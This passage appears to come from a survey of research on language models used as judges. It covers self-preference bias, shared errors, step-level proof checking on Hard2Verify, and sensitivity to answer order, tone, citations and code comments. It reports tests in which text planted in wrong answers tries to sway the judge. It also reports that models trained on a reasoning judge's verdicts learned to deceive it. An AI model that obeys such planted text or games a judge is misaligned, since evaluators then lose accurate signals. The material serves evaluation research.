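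*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of shared misconceptions using medical images. Six small vision-language models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

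The researchers then had the models answer the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it. Favouritism can't explain these repeated mistakes, because the models didn't see the first answer. It helped to turn the disagreement between two possible answers into a narrow question about the image and have the model answer it without seeing either answer.

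There is also evidence of real favouritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges guess whether they had written each output. They favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them, particularly for code.

Without an answer key, the two causes are hard to tell apart. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, and the two GPT models did so the most. One of them, Terra, had the most negative bias of any judge when measured by scores instead of ranks, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers. Each judge may simply apply the same medical views when writing and when judging.

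According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to check their own solutions became much better at checking both their own and other models' solutions.

### Errors shared between models

A different model helps less as a judge if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of the text. The more similar the judge's solutions were to the generator's, the more of the generator's wrong answers the judge accepted.

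*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how shared errors distort rankings when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If the judge and another model choose the same wrong option, the judge marks that answer correct. Judges therefore overestimated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. They underestimated stronger models, which lose points whenever they are right and the judge is wrong.

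A model can usefully judge answers from another model by the same developer, as the two Gemini models in TCS-BENCH show. Its usefulness depends on how often the two models fail on the same problems, which a developer can measure on a sample with known answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) recommends choosing a judge whose errors differ from the generator's, and predicts that a fixed judge will miss a growing share of errors as the generator improves.

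Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can add. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between two systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

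## Hard2Verify: checking olympiad proofs step by step

When the answer is a proof, a judge that solves the problem itself gains little from comparing results, because the problem usually states the result. Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One proof rewrites the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) and notes that any three consecutive whole numbers include an even number and a multiple of 3. Another checks n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and concludes that the pattern always holds. Both end with the same true statement, but the second establishes only four cases. The judge has to check every step, because one unjustified step can invalidate the proof.

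Salesforce researchers built *Hard2Verify* in 2025 to test how well judges check each step of proofs written by strong models. GPT-5 was the best judge in the original tests, and no newer model tested on the benchmark in 2026 has a higher published score.

### How experts labelled the proofs

The benchmark has 80 recent problems from ten olympiad-level sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, divided into steps. Removing unsuitable solutions, such as those with only a few very dense steps, left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% are for open-ended questions, so a judge can't pass by remembering a final answer.

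Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled each step as correct or incorrect. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. A step is correct only if its calculations and logic hold and any theorem it uses applies. A step that rests on an earlier mistake is also incorrect, even if its own reasoning is sound. In the guidelines' example, step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, so both steps are incorrect.

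The annotators marked 780 steps, or 42%, as incorrect. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

### The 2025 scores

The researchers tested 23 language models, which wrote their reasoning before labelling the steps, and six process reward models. Balanced accuracy is again the average of the acceptance rate a and the rejection rate r. The main metric, balanced F1, is their harmonic mean,

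2ar / (a + r),

which is low if either rate is low. A judge that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a balanced F1 of 0.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Balanced F1, steps | Balanced accuracy, whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.7% |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 75.3 | 83.2% |
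| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 97.4% | 47.7% | 64.0 | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open) | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 57.0% |

Weak judges mostly missed errors and rarely marked correct steps as wrong. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B accepted nearly every step, right or wrong. The best open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about the same as o3 but 11 points below GPT-5. Every other open language model except the smaller gpt-oss-20b had a step-level score of 64 or less. Closed models did not always score higher than open ones, though, since both gpt-oss models beat Claude Sonnet 4.

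The process reward models did poorly, with a best step-level score of 60.3. They typically learn to predict whether a step could still lead to the right final answer rather than whether the step is justified.

A judge can reject a flawed solution by flagging any one of its steps, so it may get the overall verdict right without finding the mistake. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and accepted 36 of the 42 correct ones. Its balanced F1 fell to 69.7 when it was asked directly for the first incorrect step, and to 75.7 when the researchers used the first step it had marked wrong in the step-by-step task.

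In one typical miss, a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equality held in general but proved it for only one input. The open judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

### Judges in 2026

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whole solutions from Hard2Verify and on 987 human-graded proofs from IMO-GradingBench. They also trained a small Qwen model to check proofs. To label the training data, they had Claude models write each step in both ordinary language and Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. After a second model sorted out syntax failures, they used the program's result as the label for the ordinary-language step.

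| Judge | Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.1% | 53.8% |

Fable 5.1 scored 86.0%, below GPT-5's 89.7% in 2025, but it isn't necessarily a worse judge. The prompts differed, and with only 42 correct solutions, each one changes the score by 1.2 points. The prompt and answer format can change scores a lot. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 77.6% in the original tests but 52.4% when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested it and counted unreadable answers as wrong. Part of the trained Qwen3-4B's higher score on Hard2Verify may therefore come from learning the answer format.

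At the step level, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, repeated the original test with GPT-5.4 and got a balanced F1 of 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4. Under this prompt, the judge lists defects instead of labeling every step, so it may list the original mistake but omit later steps that rest on it. The strict rule counts those omissions as misses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is therefore not evidence that it is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

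More advanced mathematics is harder to check. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level for *AdvancedMathBench* and had experts mark the errors. They kept proofs on which a smaller model gave conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly, so the set is harder than a random sample. A separate model also checked whether each judge's explanation matched the experts' analysis.

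| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with a matching explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an explanation that didn't match the experts'. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error.

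Models also have difficulty assigning partial credit. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had models grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two human experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The tested models included Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but not the strongest models of late 2026. Inserted errors may also differ from natural ones.

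### Longer thinking and repeated checks

The Salesforce researchers varied the reasoning effort of three judges on the step-level task. From low to high effort, balanced F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20b and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5 improved by 12.3%, which implies a rise from about 76 to 86. They also took a majority vote on each step across up to 16 low-effort judgments from gpt-oss-20b, but this hardly changed its score. They argue that because proof checking is sequential, a judge benefits more from extra time on each step than from several rushed attempts.

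The voting rule may also matter. Suppose each of five judgments has an independent 40% chance of flagging a wrong step and a 5% chance of flagging a correct one. A majority flags the wrong step 32% of the time. If one flag is enough, the rate rises to 92%, but 23% of correct steps are also flagged. The one-flag rule, known as pessimistic verification, suits judges that miss many errors and raise few false alarms.

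Kong and colleagues tested the stricter rule, which accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks, on 94 proofs with a judge they had trained. Under this rule, the judge rejected 85.0% of flawed proofs, up from 77.0%, and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, down from 81.4%. Combining several judgments can therefore help with proofs even where a majority vote doesn't.

Another option is to merge the judges' findings. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b list defects independently, then had a model check and combine the lists. This method beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, although a single copy of gpt-oss-120b did worse than those models. It cost 8% as much as running Opus 4.6, while a version in which the copies debated the defects cost about 16% as much.

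Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tried to reduce false alarms by having a model rewrite the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. In one Hard2Verify solution, an early result is that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly infers from this that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, but the set could contain 1 and −2. In the rewritten proof, the early result appears beside the lemma that misuses it, so the judge doesn't have to search for it.

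When GPT-5.4 mini judged each proof eight times and a single flag was enough to reject a step, this method and ordinary judging both found around 90% of the incorrect steps. The modules reduced false flags per proof by 28%. Checking the original steps one at a time worked less well, and Mahdavi and colleagues also found no benefit from judging steps separately.

Research papers remained much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors.

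### Solving and checking

The Salesforce researchers compared how well models write and check solutions by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge its own solutions. For nearly every problem, the share of steps a model labelled correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that judges need not be as strong as the models they check.

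However, the comparison is weak evidence. If 4 of a solution's 10 steps are correct, a judge that marks every step wrong labels 60% of them correctly, while the solving score is 40%. The strict rule also makes many labels easy once a judge has found an early mistake, because the steps that depend on it count as wrong too.

Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on solving 31 doctoral-level problems and on checking proofs for the same problems. Better solvers tended to reject more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they also tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so solving ability was only weakly related to the overall checking score (0.21). GPT-5.5 solved the most problems (62%) but accepted only 53% of valid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the problems and accepted 96% of valid proofs, but it rejected fewer than half of the flawed ones.

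Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on problems with final answers. Its success rate on similar problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its balanced accuracy on IMO-GradingBench fell from 53.8% to 52.4%. Training on proof checking for the same number of updates raised balanced accuracy to 66.4%.

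### Choosing between two proofs

A judge that checks proofs step by step can pick the valid proof from a pair if it accepts that proof and rejects the flawed one. Hard2Verify doesn't test this choice directly, but GPT-5's accuracy at it can be estimated from how often it judges valid and flawed solutions correctly. If its errors on the two proofs were independent, it would give both the same verdict in 19% of pairs. If it guessed in those pairs and was right half the time, its pairwise accuracy would equal its balanced accuracy, 89.7%.

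This figure applies to a random valid proof paired with a random flawed one, usually for a different problem. Accuracy could be lower when both proofs address the same problem, because knowing which problems models tend to get wrong would no longer help the judge. On another set of labelled proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues showed how much such cues can help. Their rule rejected every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle" and accepted the rest only if they contained a line of three dashes, which OpenAI's reasoning models often used between sections. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, but it could not pick out the valid proof from two for the same triangle problem because it would reject both.

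A direct selection test also showed a much smaller benefit than balanced accuracy might suggest. The small model that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on Lean labels chose one of 16 proofs for each IMO-GradingBench problem. It picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random selection. Some problems may have had few correct proofs, which would limit the gain for any judge.

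If both proofs are flawed, step labels don't show which is better. A proof with a small slip in step 2 may be easy to repair, but under the strict rule that slip can make eight later steps incorrect. A fatal gap in the last step makes only one step incorrect. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. Step labels also can't rank two valid proofs by clarity or elegance.

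It is unclear whether a judge should compare proofs directly or score each one separately. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), separate scoring selected better proofs than knockout or all-pairs tournaments for every number of candidates tested, but Mahdavi and colleagues got their best results by combining separate scoring with direct comparison.

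## Order, style and misleading content: judge accuracy by condition

A judge that goes only by content should give the same verdict when two answers swap places, when the wrong one gets longer, or when a variable in a program is renamed. Several benchmarks test this by changing how a pair looks without changing the correct verdict. In these tests, thinking made judges much less sensitive to the order of the answers but hardly helped them resist an angry tone or a fake citation.

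### Pairs of programs

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, collected 5,352 pairs based on contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which also supplied JudgeBench's coding pairs. Strong models of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the answers, and the judge has to choose without running any code. There are three tasks:

- Code generation (2,103 pairs): one program passes all the tests and the other fails at least one.
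- Code repair (2,409 pairs): the judge sees a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two attempts to fix it.
- Test generation (840 pairs): the judge sees a problem and two tests, each consisting of an input and the output a correct program should give. One of the outputs is wrong.

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers up to n that are divisible by 4 or 6. One test might pair the input 100 with the output 33, and the other might pair 50 with 18. The second test is wrong because the correct count is 12 + 8 − 4 = 16. The judge has no program to read in this task, so it must work out both outputs itself.

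Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows ten of them.

| Judge | Long reasoning | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
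| Qwen 32B, R1-distilled | yes | 67.1% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | yes | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Self-Taught, 70B | no | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | no | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 56.0% |

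Qwen3-8B beat both 70B judges by more than 9 points on average, although it did little better than guessing on tests. Part of Qwen3-8B's lead may come from a newer base model, since both 70B judges are fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-70B, which dates from 2024. The R1-distilled Qwen and Qwen2.5-Coder are more similar, as both are from the Qwen2.5 family and are the same size. The distilled model scored 10.5 points higher, even though Qwen2.5-Coder had extra training on code.

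RM-R1-32B is that same distilled model with further training as a judge, and it scored 5.1 points lower. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges see too little code in training. That would fit RM-R1, because Chen and colleagues dropped many code pairs from its training data. RM-R1 also used its own prompt, which could explain part of the difference.

### Answer order

Accuracy on CodeJudgeBench differed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second, and reasoning judges were also affected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct answer came first in code generation but when it came second in code repair, so one fixed adjustment couldn't correct its bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order.

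The order of the answers matters more when a judge has to pick one from several. AceReason-Nemotron-14B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs of programs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. Jiang and colleagues also required the judge to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five candidates written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. AceReason did this 29.9% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37.2%, probably because AceReason more strongly preferred one position.

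A judge can be equally accurate in both orders and still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. This would happen if it changed 30% of its verdicts, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Subramanian counted changed verdicts on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. GPT-5.6 changed 9.7% of its verdicts without reasoning (about 34 pairs) and 1.4% with it (about 5). Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning changed 2.6%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning changed 29.3%. The GPT-5.6 figures are good evidence that reasoning itself reduces changed verdicts, since they compare the same model with and without it. Training can also help, for example by rewarding the judge for being right in both orders, as Whitehouse and colleagues did with J1.

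Scoring each program separately removes the order effect but lowers accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, roughly half of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs and tied in 46.6%. Counting half of the ties as correct gives an accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when the model read both programs together.

### Names and comments in code

In the later version of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested changes specific to code. Every judge was sensitive to variable names and misleading comments as well as to answer order.

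Honest comments have only a small effect. Removing all comments from the programs lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%. Showing the generator's whole response, including its explanation of the code, raised accuracy to 71.4%. But an explanation can mislead. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* found that judges respond to how fluent the attached reasoning is as well as to whether it is true.

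*CodeCrash* (2025) tested how well models predict a program's output when the code contains misleading text. The text lowered accuracy by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. Models trained for long reasoning were misled less. A judge that traces each program makes the same kind of prediction, so reasoning should help it too, though perhaps not by the same amount.

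The judge's own prompt is another source of variation. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes code judges as sensitive to prompt design and task format.

### Eight conditions

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers, knowing exactly how the two answers in each pair differed. They started with 2,092 questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. For most questions, GPT-4o expanded the known correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a flawed version with one planted error. If a separate check found the error too obvious, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. There were four kinds of error, with 523 pairs for each.

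| Condition | What the researchers changed or checked |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | The wrong answer contains one plausible but unsupported claim |
| Reversed logic | The wrong answer turns one relationship around, such as cause and effect |
| Overclaim | The wrong answer states a qualified claim as absolute |
| Omission | The wrong answer leaves out an essential limit, such as when a drug is unsafe |
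| Style | Both answers get a more formal, authoritative tone |
| Length | The wrong answer grows to about twice its length |
| Order | The two answers change places |
| Explanation | After a correct verdict, a separate model checks whether the judge named the planted error |

For style, length and order, a judge succeeds only if it is right both before and after the change.

### Two ways of choosing hard pairs

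Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most conditions, so Li and colleagues also made two harder subsets. The first, Hard-Empirical, consists of the 245 pairs that at least one judge got wrong.

This way of choosing pairs distorts the scores. A judge that makes 30 errors on the 2,092 pairs has an accuracy of 98.6%, but all 30 errors are in the subset, where its accuracy is 87.8%. A judge that makes 150 errors scores 92.8% on the full set and 38.8% on the subset. Adding a weak eighth judge would raise the other seven judges' scores on the subset, because it would bring in pairs that they all got right. GPT-4o-mini's 12.5% on invented facts in Hard-Empirical, compared with 67% on the full set, results mostly from this selection.

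CodeJudgeBench's difficulty levels have a similar problem, because they depend on how many strong judges got each pair right. Several reasoning judges scored below 40% on its hardest code-generation pairs, but they wouldn't necessarily score below chance on new problems of similar difficulty.

The second subset, Hard-Constructed, avoids this circularity because Gemini 2.5 Pro made 139 pairs harder without using any judge's errors. It added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one, leaving the planted error in place.

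### Which conditions reasoning judges handle

The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly. In the first three columns, which use the full set, a pair counts as correct only if the verdict is correct both before and after the change.

| Judge | Style | Length | Order | Hard-Constructed, all | Invented facts, hard | Omissions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
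| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 72.9% | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

The experiment doesn't compare any judge with and without thinking. The two Gemini models are reasoning models, and the last three models are not. Li and colleagues don't say whether the Claude judges used extended thinking, and they limited every judge to 1,024 output tokens.

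The Gemini models did clearly better than the last three models on length and order, and on invented facts in the hard subset. Style made little difference to any model except GPT-4o-mini. The Gemini models scored at least 96% on both reversed logic and overclaims in the full set.

The pattern reverses on hard omissions, where Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, two of the three weakest judges overall, scored highest. With only 30 such pairs, each score could easily be off by 15 points, but nothing suggests that reasoning helped. An omission may leave no false sentence for the judge to find, while the correct answer in this subset has a small visible flaw. On the full set, where the correct answer has no added flaw, six of the judges caught 92–95% of omissions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 86%.

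The explanation scores are too uncertain to rank the judges. On Hard-Empirical, 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct verdicts came with a supporting explanation, but the 95% interval runs from 11% to 78%. For GPT-4o-mini the figure was 75%, but it gave so few correct verdicts that only 20.3% of all pairs got both a correct verdict and a supporting explanation.

The measured sizes also depend on which model planted the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the wrong answers to 200 of the questions, every judge did worse on all four kinds of error. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on invented facts fell 40 points, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors about equally subtle. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same on every kind of error except omissions.

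### JudgeBench with added biases

Li and colleagues also ran the seven judges on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, an adversarial version whose 1,178 pairs contain inserted biases. The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% | −15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% | −18.5 |
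| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% | −33.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% | −50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% | −40.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8% | 8.4% | −28.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 7.5% | −28.2 |

The Gemini models lost the least accuracy even though they started with the highest. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini lost less than GPT-4o only because they started low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge of planted errors, but it trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 18.5 points on JudgeBench, where a judge more often has to solve a problem.

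Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 17.7 points in JudgeBench's knowledge category and none in its reasoning category. That fits the earlier contrast between derivation and recall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's results do not, since it lost about 14 points in both categories.

### Length, tone and citations

Subramanian's November 2026 comparison includes 14 decision models, which give a probability for each option and write no text. On a sample of RM-Bench pairs, their accuracy was 12.9 to 33.1 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the correct answer was. The drop was 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 19.2 for Haiku 5.5. Subramanian did not run this test on the thinking judges. In the earlier RM-Bench results, the drop was 12.8 points for the best RM-R1 model and 24.7 for GPT-4o, which suggests that long reasoning reduces the drop.

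Giving the judge a reference answer nearly removed the gap. It fell from 12.9 points to 0.1 for the decision model Jev, and the much weaker Kev-4B went from a loss of 26.0 points to a gain of 1.9. GPT-5.6 had written the references with reasoning switched on, so the reasoning was done once per question and the judge only had to compare final answers, whatever their style. This works only for questions with one definite answer.

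Thinking helped much less against changes in tone and added citations. Subramanian used CALM, a collection of answer pairs for testing biases in judges. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed when one answer differed as described.

| Change | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Opus 5.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer cites a book | 33% | 29% | 31% |
| Worse answer cites a web address | 32% | 30% | 27% |
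| Better answer sounds angry | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Better answer sounds fearful | 82% | 78% | 71% |
| Better answer sounds sad | 79% | 69% | 58% |
| Worse answer is longer | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Not every changed verdict is a mistake, since someone might reasonably prefer a calm answer to an angry one, but the judges were instructed to put correctness first. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 also checked whether each rewritten answer kept its content, and the results hardly changed when Subramanian counted only the answers that passed. A judge may check the substance correctly and still choose based on tone, in which case more checking wouldn't help.

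### Planted instructions

An answer can also contain text meant to influence the judge. Subramanian added such text to the wrong answer in 300 pairs, half from JudgeBench and half from LLMBar, a test of instruction following. All judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading. One of the three kinds of planted text did the most damage overall, and these are the shares of correct verdicts that it reversed:

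| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 2.3% |
| Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 2.3% |
| Five decision models | 0.0–4.7% |
| Nine other decision models | 16.7–49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | 77.3% |

Reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.6, which already resisted the planted text well without it. Five models that write no text did about as well as the large general models, so reasoning isn't necessary for resistance. Haiku 5.5's accuracy even rose, from 74.6% to 88.1%, presumably because it treated the planted text as evidence that the answer was wrong.

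Thinking could help small judges the most, but Subramanian didn't run this test on Qwen3.5-4B with thinking switched on. The rates also apply only to three fixed texts, and an attacker who adapted the text to a particular judge might succeed more often.

### Errors in long contexts

In medicine or law, the evidence against an answer may be somewhere in a long document. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LRBench, which has more than 100,000 labelled examples from medicine, law and academic reviewing. The labels mark violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, grounding in the source, fairness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Even leading judges had difficulty finding subtle reasoning errors in long contexts.

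Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a judge, Judge-R1, to search in several rounds before deciding. In all three fields, it outperformed judges that answer in a single turn. A judge has to find the relevant passage before it can reason about it, so searching may help where longer thinking alone would not.

Subramanian's results on LongRewardBench support the same conclusion. On 243 pairs with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 scored 81.3% without reasoning and 82.7% with it, a difference of about three pairs. Opus 5.5 with thinking scored 71.8%, slightly below Haiku 5.5 without thinking.

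The labels may hide some of the benefit of thinking. *LongRM* (2025) ranked the answers with automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference for summaries. A judge that correctly prefers the more accurate summary can lose a point if the other summary uses more of the reference's words.

### Failures by category

| Failure | Trigger | Measured size | Does thinking reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
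| Order | The answers change places | GPT-5.6 without reasoning changes 9.7% of its JudgeBench verdicts | Yes, to 1.4%, but some reasoning judges still show large gaps on code |
| Length and formatting | The wrong answer is more elaborate | GPT-5.6 and Haiku 5.5 lose 11–19 points on RM-Bench without reasoning | Probably; a reference answer nearly removes the gap |
| Tone | The better answer sounds angry, fearful or sad | GPT-5.6 without reasoning changes 79–91% of its verdicts | Slightly, to 69–86% |
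| Citations | The worse answer cites a book or web address | GPT-5.6 without reasoning changes 32–33% of its verdicts | Hardly, to 29–30% |
| Names and comments in code | New variable names or misleading comments | All CodeJudgeBench judges are sensitive; misleading text costs 23.2% when models predict outputs | Partly; the loss is 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning |
| Invented facts | One plausible but unsupported claim | Judges get 27–81% of 39 hard pairs right | Probably, though no test isolates it |
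| Omissions | A missing qualification | Judges get 33–57% of 30 hard pairs right | No sign of it |
| Planted instructions | Text in the wrong answer addresses the judge | 2.3% of correct verdicts reversed for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B | Little room to improve for GPT-5.6; untested for Qwen3.5-4B |
| Long contexts | The judge needs evidence from a long text | GPT-5.6 without reasoning gets 18.7% of pairs wrong | Hardly, to 17.3%; searching may help more |

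## Training models on the verdicts of reasoning judges

Benchmarks such as JudgeBench test a judge on a fixed set of answers. When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the model's answers keep changing in whatever direction the judge rewards. A judge that does well on a benchmark may therefore still be a poor guide for training. Models trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts solved more problems in two studies of correctness, but learned to deceive the judge in a study of general answer quality.

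### Matches between eight answers

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Models*, the published version of *Reward Reasoning Model*, used RRM-32B to train a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from a collection called WebInstruct, and the training used no reference answers. The 7B model wrote eight answers to each question. For each answer, the researchers drew four random opponents, and RRM-32B judged the resulting 32 matches. (Eight answers form only 28 different pairs, so some pairs must have met more than once.)

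The researchers then converted the results into Elo ratings. In the usual form of the system, an answer with rating a should beat an answer with rating b with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400)).

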